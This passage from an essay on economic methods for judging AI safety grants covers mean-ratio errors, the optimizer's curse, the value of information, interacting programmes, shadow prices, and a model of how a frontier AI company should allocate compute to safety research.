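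Sempere's low price can't support the claim of underfunding either. He got $5.4 million by dividing money by risk, without looking at what any project achieves. He would have got the same figure whether the cheapest real reduction in risk cost $5 million per basis point or $500 billion. At $500 billion, even a government that valued its citizens' lives at $10 million each should decline to buy it.

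## Rare harms and estimates that span orders of magnitude

Sempere's estimate of what the safety field had achieved ranged from 1 to 200 basis points, and the effect of a single grant can be even harder to estimate. The net benefit formula takes only one figure for each proposal's effect. That figure should be the mean, which is the average of the possible effects weighted by their probabilities.

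The mean is the right summary because every basis point adds the same amount, λ, to net benefit. Writing E[ ] for the mean,

E[INB] = λE[ΔE] − E[ΔC]

If the mean effect is positive, a proposal passes when E[ΔC]/E[ΔE] is below λ. The analyst averages the costs and effects separately, then divides.

### The mean-ratio error

Suppose a $10 million grant has an equal chance of averting 0.1 or 10 basis points. The mean effect is 5.05 basis points, so the grant costs about $2 million per expected basis point. An analyst might instead calculate the cost per basis point in each case, $100 million and $1 million, and average the two to get $50.5 million. At a threshold of $15 million per basis point, the grant passes on the first calculation and fails on the second.

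A funder that made 100 independent grants like this would spend $1 billion and avert about 505 basis points, at roughly $2 million per basis point. The failures would contribute only five of the 505, but the mean ratio gives them half the weight.

Health economists used both methods until Stinnett and Paltiel (1997), in *Estimating CE ratios under second-order uncertainty*, asked which was correct. They showed that the ratio of means follows directly from the theory of cost-effectiveness analysis, while the mean ratio is internally inconsistent and can lead to inefficient choices. For example, a grant that averts exactly 1 basis point for $10 million has a mean ratio of $10 million per basis point, so it looks five times better than the gamble even though it averts a fifth as much on average.

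Inverting the ratio helps only if the cost is known. The gamble averts either 0.01 or 1 basis point per $1 million, and the average of 0.505 gives the right price of about $2 million per basis point. But suppose a project is certain to avert 1 basis point and is equally likely to cost $1 million or $19 million. It averts an average of 0.53 basis points per $1 million, which implies a price of $1.9 million, even though its expected cost is $10 million.

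These summaries can be far apart. In Sempere's benchmark based on safety research, the mean price is about $94 billion per basis point and the median is $26.7 million. The same simulation has a mean effect of about 0.136 basis points per $1 million, which implies a price of $7.4 million per basis point. In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, Sempere warns that the mean of an inverse is not the inverse of the mean, but he doesn't say which figure a donor should use.

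A donor with $1 million to give knows the cost and wants the largest expected effect, so the right benchmark is $7.4 million per basis point. A proposal with an expected price of $15 million per basis point would beat the median but do less good than the research it was meant to improve on. The $94 billion figure is a mean ratio, so it is useless for this purpose.

However, the mean can depend almost entirely on the best cases. Suppose a funder's median estimate for a grant is 1 basis point, with 90% confidence that the truth lies between 0.1 and 10. If the uncertainty is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, the mean is the median times e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of that logarithm. The mean is then about 2.7 basis points. If the funder keeps the same median but widens the range to between 0.01 and 100, the mean rises to about 50.

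The grant now looks 19 times better only because the funder is less sure about it. Nearly nine tenths of the new mean comes from effects above 100 basis points, which together have a 5% chance of occurring. If that 5% is well founded, the grant is that valuable. But people usually choose the ends of such a range with much less thought than the middle.

### The optimizer's curse

Errors do more damage when a funder uses the estimates to choose between proposals. A proposal can reach the top of a list because it is good or because somebody overestimated it, so the highest estimate is probably too high even if each estimate is unbiased. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Auctions have a similar problem because the bidder who most overvalues the prize tends to win it. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a 1969 sale of oil leases in Alaska in which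 the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids totalled $370 million.

Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option expects 0.85 on average but gets zero. This disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart, but more slowly than the original paper reported. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) raised the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 for options whose true values are one standard deviation apart. The chance of picking the best option in that case is 73%.

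Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the optimizer isn't necessarily making bad decisions. In the example, picking the highest estimate is still the best strategy, and only the forecast is wrong. But picking the highest estimate is no longer the best strategy when some estimates are less reliable than others. The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, simulated 30 charities whose true effects all came from the same distribution, but made the errors four times as large for half of them, the "speculative" charities. A speculative charity had the highest estimate 93% of the time. A donor who ignored the speculative charities and picked the highest estimate among the rest saved nearly twice as many lives as one who picked the highest estimate overall.

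Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards a prior, which is what the funder would have expected from a proposal of that kind before evaluating it:

adjusted estimate = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior

α = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true effects)²)

The noisier an estimate is, the further it moves toward the prior. The table shows this adjustment for four invented proposals that cost $10 million each. The prior is 1 basis point, and true effects have a standard deviation of 1 around it. Errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for the first two proposals and 2 for the others, so α, the weight on the estimate, is 0.8 for the first two and 0.2 for the others.

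| Proposal | Estimate (basis points) | α | Adjusted estimate | Rank before | Rank after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside evaluation | 3.0 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 3 | 1 |
| Training programme | 2.5 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 4 | 2 |
| Policy campaign | 6.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1 | 3 |
| New research agenda | 4.0 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 2 | 4 |

A funder with $20 million that trusted the raw estimates would choose the policy campaign and the research agenda, hoping to avert 10 basis points. It should expect to avert 3.6, which is less than the 4.8 that evaluation and training would avert.

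But α depends on the ratio of the two spreads, so noisy estimates don't always need a heavy discount. If the true effects of policy campaigns and new research agendas vary four times as widely as the table assumes, α rises to 0.8 for them too. Their adjusted estimates become 5.0 and 3.4, which restores the original order. Supporters of speculative grants often argue that a few of them will be enormously valuable. If they are right, the true effects vary widely and the correction changes little.

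In practice, funders see only estimates, which mix true differences with errors. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, reduced the bias in online experiments at Meta by using data to set the prior. A safety funder has no comparable set of results. Its estimates may also share errors, such as an exaggerated risk of catastrophe. According to titotal, correlated errors weaken the winner's curse, so a funder that treated them as independent would correct too much.

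GiveWell discounts weak evidence, though it makes no explicit correction for the curse. It multiplies its estimate for deworming programmes by 0.13 because the claimed rise in income comes almost entirely from follow-ups to one experiment. As titotal points out, this method treats each charity in isolation, and the more uncertain estimate may still have an unfair advantage. Even so, a safety funder could start with similar discounts, provided it sets them before it sees which proposals rank near the top.

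### Acceptability curves

Health economists often report uncertainty as the probability that a treatment passes the threshold. They simulate the costs and effects many times and record the share of simulations in which INB is positive at each of a range of thresholds. The graph of that share against λ is the cost-effectiveness acceptability curve.

The curve leaves out how much the funder gains or loses. In a hypothetical example, three programmes each cost $10 million and λ is $15 million per basis point.

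| Programme | Possible effects | Chance that INB is positive | Expected INB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 95% chance of averting 0.8 basis points, otherwise nothing | 95% | $1.4 million |
| B | 10% chance of averting 20 basis points, otherwise nothing | 10% | $20 million |
| C | 90% chance of averting 1 basis point, 10% chance of adding 5 | 90% | −$4 million |

A funder that required at least a 50% chance of passing would approve A and C and reject B. Yet B is worth far more than A, and C does enough harm in its bad cases to be a poor buy. B's curve would stay at 10% however high the threshold rose, while its expected net benefit kept growing. C's curve would be at 90% for any threshold above $10 million, although its expected net benefit is negative until the threshold reaches $25 million.

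Spieker, Illenberger and colleagues (2019), in *Net benefit separation and the determination curve*, add that when analysts build the curve by resampling trial data, it behaves more like a p-value than a probability. A low value can mean either that the treatment is poor or that the evidence is thin. They note that a graph of net benefit with its margin of error avoids this ambiguity. Such a graph would also show a safety funder how bad C's bad cases are.

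### What it is worth to find out

A low chance of passing can still be a reason to investigate. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the gain from learning the truth before choosing instead of after. In the notation of Smith (2023), in *Considering Risk Aversion in Economic Evaluation*, it is

EVPI = Σ p(s) max NB(j, s) − max Σ p(s) NB(j, s)

Here s is a possible state of the world, p(s) is its probability, and NB(j, s) is the net benefit of option j in that state. Each maximum is over the options, and each sum is over the states. In the first term the funder picks the best option after learning the state, while in the second it has to pick one option for all states.

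Suppose a $20 million programme has a 10% chance of averting 10 basis points and otherwise does nothing. Its mean effect is 1 basis point, so at λ = $15 million per basis point its expected INB is 15 − 20 = −$5 million. The funder should decline it and get zero. If the funder could first find out whether the programme works, it would fund it only in the 10% of cases where it does, gaining 150 − 20 = $130 million each time. The EVPI is therefore 0.1 × 130 − 0 = $13 million, so the funder should be willing to pay up to that amount to learn for certain whether the programme works, even though the programme currently fails the threshold.

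Real studies give uncertain answers, so they are worth less than a perfect study. Suppose a pilot gives a positive result for 80% of programmes that work and 10% of those that don't. It would come back positive 17% of the time (8% true positives and 9% false ones). If the funder went ahead only after a positive result, its expected gain would be 0.08 × $150 million − 0.17 × $20 million = $8.6 million, before the cost of the pilot. If 60% of useless programmes also produced a positive result, the pilot would be worth nothing, because even after a positive result the programme would have only a 13% chance of working, too low to justify its $20 million cost.

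The EVPI also depends on the threshold. At $20 million per basis point, the funder is indifferent about the programme and the EVPI reaches $18 million. It stays at $18 million for any higher threshold, because the funder would then pay for the programme without further evidence, and the only benefit of the information would be a nine-in-ten chance of saving $20 million.

Researchers can't measure averted risk directly, but they can study earlier steps, such as whether a company will adopt a method or whether the method still works on larger models. A result like that may also bear on dozens of other grants, and its total value is then the sum of its value to each.

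### The dismal theorem

All these calculations assume that the mean exists. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, proved that in some circumstances expected losses have no limit, a result known as the dismal theorem. He asked how much people should give up now to have one more unit of consumption in the future, for certain. With today's consumption set to 1 and future consumption c, the answer is

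M = βE[U′(c)] / U′(1)

where U′ is the satisfaction from one more unit of consumption and β discounts the future. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, sets out the conditions under which M is infinite:

- People stay averse to risk however little they have left. In technical terms, relative risk aversion remains above zero as consumption approaches zero.
- Nobody knows the spread, s, of the distribution that future growth comes from. The prior probability of a large spread falls only as a power of s, in proportion to s^(−k).
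- People have a finite number of observations, n, from which to estimate that spread.

Consumption must also have no floor above zero. Under these conditions the distribution of future growth has a fat tail, meaning the probability of a disaster falls slowly as its size increases. If we measure size by the fall in the logarithm of consumption, and n + k is 10, doubling the fall from 10 to 20 makes the disaster about 1,000 times less likely. If relative risk aversion is 2, it also makes an extra unit of consumption about 485 million times more valuable. More observations make the probability fall faster, but for large enough disasters the value of extra consumption always rises faster than the probability falls.

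Weitzman removed the infinity by setting a minimum level of consumption, which he based on the value of a statistical life. If that value is 100 times annual consumption per person, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption, and if it is 1,000 times, the floor is 0.1%. He argued that the result then depends heavily on the floor, and that nobody knows how to set it.

His critics have attacked each step. One reply is that M concerns only the first unit people set aside. An infinite value for that unit means they should save something for the future, but the best amount to save can still be finite. Millner answers that this reply assumes people can transfer consumption to the future with certainty. If a policy only changes the odds of disaster, an infinite value can arise again.

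Other critics dispute the fat tail. Millner shows that a different, equally defensible prior makes the tail thin. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, shows that a fat tail isn't enough without strong enough risk aversion, and finds that historical collapses in consumption don't have a fat enough tail. That evidence is limited because the historical record can't include a disaster that killed everyone.

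Millner considers the objection to the utility function the most robust. Nordhaus points out that if zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth is one in 10^1,000,000. Nobody behaves this way or seems to think they should. If extinction is extremely but not infinitely bad, the expected loss is finite, but the question of how bad extinction is remains open. Millner regards this as an ethical question that climate economists had neglected.

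A safety funder that counts only deaths among people alive today has already answered that question. The harm can't exceed about 8 billion deaths, so the mean exists and the theorem doesn't apply. Weitzman's warning about arbitrary limits matters only for some comparisons. If two grants lower the probability of the same catastrophe, its size multiplies both scores equally, so their ranking stays the same. The limit can affect the ranking when one grant aims to prevent extinction and the other hospital cyberattacks, especially if the funder counts future generations.

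Nordhaus also points out that if no policy could stop the worst asteroids, they should not affect the choice of policy, even if they dominate the expected loss. The same reasoning applies to choosing grants.

### The case for adjusting effects for risk

Using the mean treats a sure gain and a gamble with the same average as equally good. Patients often disagree. Lakdawalla and Phelps (2019), in *Evaluation of Medical Technologies with Uncertain Benefits*, propose replacing the QALY with a quality- and risk-adjusted life-year. They estimate the certain gain that a patient would consider as good as the uncertain one:

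certain equivalent ≈ μ − ½rΔσ² + ⅙πrΔ(γσ³)

Here μ is the mean gain, r measures aversion to risk in health, and Δσ² is the change in the variance of outcomes. The last term concerns skewness, and π measures how much the patient values a small chance of an unusually good result. Lakdawalla and Phelps call this the "value of hope", and cite cancer patients who prefer a risky therapy with a modest chance of long survival.

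In their illustration, an uncertain gain averaging 2.0 QALYs might be worth only 1.5 certain ones. If the treatment cost £40,000, its cost per QALY would rise from £20,000 to about £26,700. The threshold can stay at £25,000, which the treatment would meet before the adjustment but not after.

For people who care about whether a catastrophe happens, this is no reason to pay more for a safety programme that surely averts 1 basis point of risk than for one with a 10% chance of averting 10. Both leave them facing the same chance of catastrophe. If the risk starts at 2%, the sure programme lowers it to 1.99%. The other programme leaves a 10% chance that the risk is 1.9% and a 90% chance that it is 2%, which also gives an overall risk of 1.99%.

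Lakdawalla and Phelps's own model supports this reply. They assume aversion to risk in quality of life, but when they add survival to the model, only the expected chance of surviving matters. Smith also argues that health systems should stay risk-neutral because they serve large populations. In Smith's example, surgery has the higher expected net benefit, but drug treatment scores slightly better after a risk-averse weighting of the probabilities. Smith proposes compensating doctors who are reluctant to use the better option, rather than changing the choice.

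A funder can still reasonably be averse to large disasters. It might consider one event that kills a billion people worse than a thousand separate events that kill a million each. That would be a reason to give more weight to deaths in the largest catastrophes, but not to prefer grants that are more certain to work. Such a funder might favour a grant with a small chance of preventing extinction over a reliable programme against smaller accidents.

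### When experts disagree

Suppose five experts estimate that a $10 million grant would avert 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 10 basis points. The mean estimate is about 2.1 basis points, which works out to $4.8 million per basis point. The median is 0.1, which works out to $100 million. With a threshold of $15 million per basis point, the grant passes only if the funder uses the mean. If the funder finds the five experts equally credible, it should use the mean, for the same reason as in the gamble between 0.1 and 10.

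Equal credibility is a strong assumption, however. Weitzman gave equal weight to 22 studies of how far the climate would warm, but acknowledged that they might not be equally reliable. Here, 96% of the mean comes from the optimist, and the grant passes as long as that expert gets more than about 6% of the weight. The funder should find out why the optimist disagrees with the others, and should remember that the highest of five estimates is the most likely to be an overestimate.

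When experts disagree about the probability of the catastrophe, the order of the arithmetic matters. Suppose one expert puts the risk at 2% and thinks a programme would remove a tenth of it, or 20 basis points. Another puts the risk at 20% and thinks the programme would remove a thousandth of it, or 2 basis points. The average effect is 11 basis points. An analyst who averaged the inputs first would multiply a risk of 11% by a reduction of 5.05% and get about 56 basis points, which is about five times too high. People who are pessimistic about AI may well be pessimistic about particular remedies too, so the funder should calculate the effect separately for each expert and then average the results.

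The same rule applies when experts disagree about whether a programme would help or harm, so the mean should include the harmful cases as negative values. Sempere's benchmark leaves them out, so comparing it with a proposal whose estimate includes them is biased against the proposal.

Information is also more valuable when a programme might do harm. Take a $10 million programme that is equally likely to avert 5 basis points or do nothing. At λ = $15 million, its expected INB is $27.5 million, and perfect information would add only $5 million because the funder would probably go ahead anyway. If the programme is instead equally likely to avert or add 5 basis points, its expected INB falls to −$10 million and the value of perfect information rises to $32.5 million. The funder should then hold back the grant and look for a study that could settle the question. If no such study exists, the programme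 fails at any threshold, because it costs $10 million and its expected effect is zero.

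## Interventions that interact, saturate or need more than money

The budget rule assumes that programmes are independent. Programmes that address the same catastrophe often aren't.

Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 10%, and two programmes would each cost $1 billion and halve whatever risk remains. The first lowers the risk from 10% to 5%, which is 500 basis points at $2 million each. The second lowers it from 5% to 2.5%, which is 250 basis points at $4 million each. The programmes are identical, but at a threshold of $3 million per basis point, whichever one the funder assesses first passes and the other fails.

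Funding only one programme is the right choice here, because one has an INB of $500 million and the two together have an INB of $250 million. But if separate analysts each compare one programme with the original 10% risk, both will report $2 million per basis point. The funder then mistakenly pays for both, expecting to avert 1,000 basis points, which is the entire risk, but averts only 750.

Overlap can also make the ranking wrong. Suppose there are three of these halving programmes and a larger one that costs $3 billion and removes nine tenths of whatever risk remains. Measured against the original risk, each small programme costs $2 million per basis point and the large one costs $3.3 million. But a funder with $3 billion could cut the risk to 1.25% with the three small programmes or to 1% with the large one.

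A different unit fixes the order in this case. If programme i removes a share fᵢ of whatever risk remains, the final risk is

R = R₀(1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)(1 − f₃)…

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each programme contributes −ln(1 − fᵢ) regardless of the others. A halving programme contributes 0.69 for $1 billion. The large programme contributes 2.30 for $3 billion, or 0.77 per $1 billion, so it ranks first. But the threshold per logarithmic unit can't stay constant, because each unit averts fewer basis points as the risk falls. The method also assumes that each programme removes the same share of the risk whatever else is funded. This assumption fails if two evaluators run similar tests, because they will mostly catch the same failures and the second will remove a smaller share than it would alone.

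### Programmes that are worthless apart

Suppose one programme evaluates AI models and another gives a regulator the power to stop dangerous ones. Neither works alone, because the regulator needs the evaluators' findings and nobody else acts on them. Evaluation costs $400 million, enforcement costs $600 million, and together they avert 400 basis points, at $2.5 million each. The pair passes a threshold of $3 million per basis point, but a funder who assesses the programmes one at a time finds that each has no effect and funds neither.

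Once both programmes exist, the same funder can make the opposite mistake. Ending either one would lose all 400 basis points, worth $1.2 billion at this threshold, so each seems to justify a budget of up to $1.2 billion. If each one's yearly cost rose to $1 billion for the same yearly effect, the funder would be right not to end just one. But the pair would cost $2 billion for a benefit worth $1.2 billion, so the funder should end both.

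Real programmes are rarely worthless on their own. A company might fix a fault that METR reports even if no regulator requires it. The error is smaller in such cases but has the same cause.

### Catastrophes worth averting one at a time

Programmes can interact even when they address unrelated catastrophes. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) studied programmes so expensive that paying for one leaves society noticeably poorer when it considers the next.

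In their simplest example, two catastrophes will each halve consumption at some future date unless society averts them. Averting either one costs 35% of consumption, both today and at that date. The satisfaction from consuming an amount C is −1/C, so losses hurt more when people have less.

| Catastrophes averted | Consumption today | Consumption later | Total satisfaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
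| None | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

People would give up 40% of consumption to avert either catastrophe, so averting either one alone is worth a cost of 35%. They would give up only 60% to avert both, so after giving up 40% for the first, they would give up a third of what remained for the second. That is less than the 35% it would cost, so society should avert one and accept the other.

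For the general case, write wᵢ for the share of consumption people would give up to avert catastrophe i, τᵢ for the share it would cost, and η for their aversion to risk, which must be above 1. Martin and Pindyck convert both shares into changes in satisfaction:

Bᵢ = (1 − wᵢ)^(1−η) − 1 and Kᵢ = (1 − τᵢ)^(1−η) − 1

They prove that the best set to avert is the one with the highest value of

(1 + sum of the Bᵢ) / (product of the (1 + Kᵢ))

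Benefits add, but costs multiply, so each extra programme needs a larger benefit relative to its cost than the last. In one example, catastrophe 1 has a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5, while catastrophes 2 and 3 each have a benefit of 0.6 and a cost of 0.25.

| Set averted | Score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1.00 |
| 2 only | 1.28 |
| 1 only | 1.33 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1.37 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.39 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.41 |

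Catastrophe 1 has the highest net benefit, 0.5 against 0.35 for each of the others, so it is the best choice if society can avert only one. A government that worked down the list would start with catastrophe 1, add catastrophe 2, and stop because adding catastrophe 3 would lower the score. It would therefore miss the best set, which excludes catastrophe 1.

Martin and Pindyck also apply the rule to seven threats, using figures they call rough. Each threat is worth averting on its own, but with η at 2, the best set to avert leaves out earthquakes and climate change. With η at 4, the best set includes climate change but leaves out earthquakes, storms and bioterrorism.

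This result matters much more to governments than to foundations. The ordinary rule works when projects are few and small relative to the economy, and this year's $1.85 billion of safety funding is tiny by that standard. A government would have to take the effect into account if it were considering spending the 15.8% of GDP in Jones's baseline, or if it faced many smaller threats. Martin and Pindyck find that if averting each threat costs 1.5% of consumption and is worth 2%, and η is 2, society should avert only about 17 of them, however many there are. With logarithmic satisfaction (η equal to 1), the ordinary rule works at any scale.

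They also prove that a project that fails the threshold on its own never belongs in the best set. A funder could then drop such projects before considering combinations, but the proof holds only because their model assumes that the projects' benefits add. It doesn't apply to evaluation and enforcement, which each fail the threshold alone but should still be funded together.

### Scoring whole portfolios

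The general remedy is to score sets of programmes instead of single programmes. If R(S) is the risk that remains when the funder pays for set S, and C(S) is the cost of the set, then

INB(S) = λ × [R(nothing) − R(S)] − C(S)

The funder chooses the set with the highest INB or, with a fixed budget, the affordable set with the lowest remaining risk. Under this rule, the funder chooses one of the two halving programmes at a threshold of $3 million, and chooses evaluation and enforcement together.

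The difficulty is the number of sets. Ten programmes make a manageable number, but 20 make about a million and 30 about a billion. Computers can search very long lists, but somebody has to estimate the remaining risk for each set. The researchers in Baig's study agreed little more often than chance about which of two single proposals was better, so we shouldn't expect reliable estimates for a billion sets.

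Most grants can be assessed separately. Two programmes that each remove 1% of the remaining risk remove 1.99% together, so adding their separate effects is accurate enough. Overlap matters when programmes remove a large share of the risk or catch the same failures. Programmes that depend on one another need to be assessed together, whatever their size.

A funder can therefore sort its proposals into small groups and look for interactions only within them. Thirty proposals in ten groups of three require eight estimates per group, or 80 in total. The funder can then treat each group as a single programme with several versions and rank the upgrades from all ten groups on one list. The ranking is reliable only if proposals that interact are in the same group. If the funder puts an evaluation proposal and the enforcement proposal it depends on in different groups, it will miss the connection.

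### Falling returns and moving thresholds

A programme can also become less cost-effective as its own funding grows. If its effect grows with the square root of its funding, the next dollar does half as much good as the average dollar so far. A programme that has averted risk at an average of $2 million per basis point would then pay $4 million for the next one. At a threshold of $3 million, the funder should have stopped at about 56% of the programme's current funding, even though the average cost is still below the threshold. More generally, if the effect is proportional to funding raised to the power α, the next basis point costs 1/α times the average.

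Large programmes can change the threshold. Suppose a foundation has $1 billion and spends $600 million on grants that cost at most $3 million per basis point, $200 million on grants at $4 million and $200 million on grants at $5 million. A new programme could absorb $400 million at $2 million per basis point. The foundation should fund it, because it would avert 200 basis points, while the two most expensive groups of grants, which it would replace, avert 90 in total. The threshold would then be at most $4 million, so a proposal at $4.5 million that would previously have passed would fail.

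*When cost-effective interventions are unaffordable* reports that health systems commonly fund some programmes that are worse value than others they leave out. These existing commitments can also make good programmes unaffordable, even if the total budget is large enough for all the good ones.

*The ethics of aggregation in cost-effectiveness analysis* argues against setting a stricter threshold for health technologies with a large total cost. It argues that the apparent link between a technology's total cost and its opportunity cost largely disappears when one considers the effects of adoption separately instead of adding them together. For a foundation, a stricter threshold for large proposals would also reward applicants for splitting them, even though twenty grants of $20 million displace as much other work as one grant of $400 million. The foundation should instead make the threshold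 stricter for all proposals as its total commitments grow.

### When money is not the only limit

Staff or computing power may run out before money does. Coefficient Giving has run short of staff, and a research group with plenty of donations may still have to wait for computing power.

Weinstein and Zeckhauser extended their budget rule to several limited resources, each with its own shadow price. If project i has benefit bᵢ and uses cᵢ units of money and gᵢ units of computing, the funder should pay for it when

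bᵢ > μcᵢ + νgᵢ

where μ is the shadow price of money and ν (nu) is the shadow price of computing. The right prices are those at which the chosen projects just use up every resource that has a positive price. If some of a resource is left over, its price is zero.

A hypothetical funder has $40 million and 4 million hours of processor time donated by a company. It can't sell the hours or buy more, but it can fund part of a project and get a proportionate part of the effect.

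| Project | Cost | Processor hours | Basis points averted | Per $1 million | Per million hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretability | $10 million | 3 million | 12 | 1.2 | 4 |
| Model evaluation | $20 million | 2 million | 14 | 0.7 | 7 |
| Theory | $30 million | 1 million | 12 | 0.4 | 12 |

Ranking the interventions by money puts interpretability first and theory last, while ranking by processor time reverses the order. A funder who follows the money ranking can support interpretability and half of evaluation before processor hours run out, leaving $20 million unspent. One who follows the processor-time ranking can support theory and half of evaluation before the money runs out, leaving 2 million processor hours unused. Either choice averts 19 basis points of risk.

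The best allocation is to do all of the evaluation project and half of each of the others. This uses up both resources and averts 26 basis points, although evaluation is not first in either ranking. The shadow prices are 0.3 basis points per $1 million and 3 basis points per million hours. At those prices, the resources that interpretability needs are worth 10 × 0.3 + 3 × 3 = 12 basis points, which is what the project averts. The same is true of theory. The resources that evaluation needs are also worth 12 basis points, but it averts 14.

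The two prices imply that a million processor hours are worth $10 million to this funder, or $10 per hour. If it could rent more processors for less than that, it should. If it could rent as many as it wanted at a fixed price, computing would become an ordinary cost and one threshold would be enough again. The funder needs a second price only when it can't freely exchange one resource for the other.

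### Compute inside an AI company

A frontier AI company faces a similar choice about how to use its computing power, or compute. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its compute among customers, safety research, and capability research, which makes its models stronger. A regulator wants to minimise the probability that humans permanently lose control of AI, subject to limits on how much service customers can lose and how long any advance in capability can be delayed, which Gan sets at 12 months. Extra compute for safety has to come from customers or capability research, and Gan asks which source would involve the smaller sacrifice.

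The baseline comes mostly from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, combined with Gan's own assumptions:

- At full speed, the company takes 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts. The probability of catastrophe over that period is 75%.
- Half of the compute goes to capability research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety. The total doubles every six months.
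- Customers can lose up to 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months.
- The danger ends once the company reaches the final level of capability.

The danger per month at capability F is

[h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger from each month spent at that level, k is the danger from each further gain in capability, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding ln 2 to S halves all later danger, so S is measured in the same logarithmic unit used to rank the halving programmes. Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, and the rest grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. Nearly tripling that share, from 5% to 14.8%, therefore speeds up learning by only about 36%.

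Taking the compute from customers doesn't change when each advance arrives. Taking it from capability research delays each advance, which gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate beforehand, but the company also spends longer at each dangerous level and customers wait longer for better models. In the baseline, a unit of compute taken from capability research reduces danger by 25% more than a unit taken from customers.

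Whether taking compute from capability research or from customers loses less service for the same reduction in danger depends on how much of the research compute customers can use once the company no longer needs it for research. If they can use all of it, delay deprives them of a lot of service, and taking compute from customers reduces danger by about a third more per unit of lost service. If they can use none of it, taking compute from capability research is better. The two options are equal when customers would end up with 63.5% of all compute.

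| Policy, with customers' losses capped at 11.5% | Probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- |
| Full speed, no change | 75.0% |
| Customers pay, safety's share constant at 14.8% | 57.7% |
| Customers pay, with most of the safety compute early | 51.0% |
| As above, but capability research also pays and customers can't use the freed compute | 50.1% |

The timing of safety work makes a large difference. Knowledge gained early protects against nearly all the danger still to come, and customers lose less from diverting compute to safety while the company has less compute and weaker models. The best schedule devotes more than a third of compute to safety at first and returns to 5% halfway to the final level of capability.

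Which source is cheaper also depends on the size of the programme, because each further unit taken from customers costs them more than the last. Once the regulator allows customers to lose more than about 30% of services, taking compute from capability research is cheaper even if they could use everything it frees. The best policies delay advances by at most 5.5 months, so the 12-month limit doesn't affect these results and its shadow price is zero.

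If the probability of catastrophe starts at 25% instead of 75%, the policy with early safety work lowers it to 14%, and the tie stays at 63.5%. People who disagree about the overall danger could therefore still agree on where the compute should come from. But other inputs can reverse the answer. If capability research takes more than 64% of compute at the start, it becomes the better source however much customers can use. Gan cites Anthropic's accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, though that includes free users and internal use. Estimates of how buyers respond to prices also favour cutting capability research, because they imply that extra service loses value quickly.

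The fall from 75% to 51% is much less reliable than the comparison between sources. Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability of catastrophe to 40%, and describes the results as a scenario rather than estimates. If the danger continues after capability reaches its final level, a constant policy with the same cap on customers' losses leaves a 99% probability of catastrophe. The model also covers only one company and uses the 12-month limit to represent its rivals.

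### Prices that change from year to year

Gan's preference for early safety work assumes that research won't become much more productive, but it may for a funder that buys AI labour. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science exam cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost $0.0004. Prices fall 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, slowing to 4.7-fold a year after two years.

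Other measurements vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one estimate of 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year and another of about threefold a year on a mathematics benchmark. Roodman and Bye also warn that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in practice. A commenter on their article argues that open-ended work needs retries, checks and human approval, so the cost of a finished task probably falls more slowly.

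Only part of a grant pays for AI labour. Suppose a $10 million research project spends $6 million on AI labour and $4 million on staff, and the price of AI labour falls by a factor of 13 each year. The danger arrives in three years, and the project's effect is proportional to the time left when it starts. The table compares this project with a policy project that has the same cost and effect today but spends everything on staff.

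| Start | Basis points averted | Cost of research project | Research, per basis point | Policy, per basis point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Now | 3 | $10 million | $3.3 million | $3.3 million |
| In one year | 2 | $4.5 million | $2.2 million | $5 million |
| In two years | 1 | $4.0 million | $4.0 million | $10 million |

The two projects are equally good today, but the funder should start the policy project now and the research project in a year. At a constant threshold of $3 million, the research project fails now, passes next year and fails again the year after. Waiting a year lowers its cost per basis point even if AI labour becomes only three times cheaper. Waiting a second year saves little more, because most of the remaining cost is staff, and the project's effect keeps shrinking as the deadline approaches.

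The threshold, λ, would also change if AI made projects cheaper. If every project became four times cheaper, a funder with the same budget could pay for projects further down its list, so λ would fall by less than three quarters. If total risk averted grows with the square root of spending, λ would fall by half.

A funder that can save money should link its thresholds across years. Let r be the yearly return on savings and p the chance that the danger arrives before the funder can use them. A dollar buys 1/λ₀ basis points this year, or an expected (1 − p)(1 + r)/λ₁ if the funder saves it for next year. The best plan makes these equal, so

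λ₁ = (1 − p)(1 + r)λ₀

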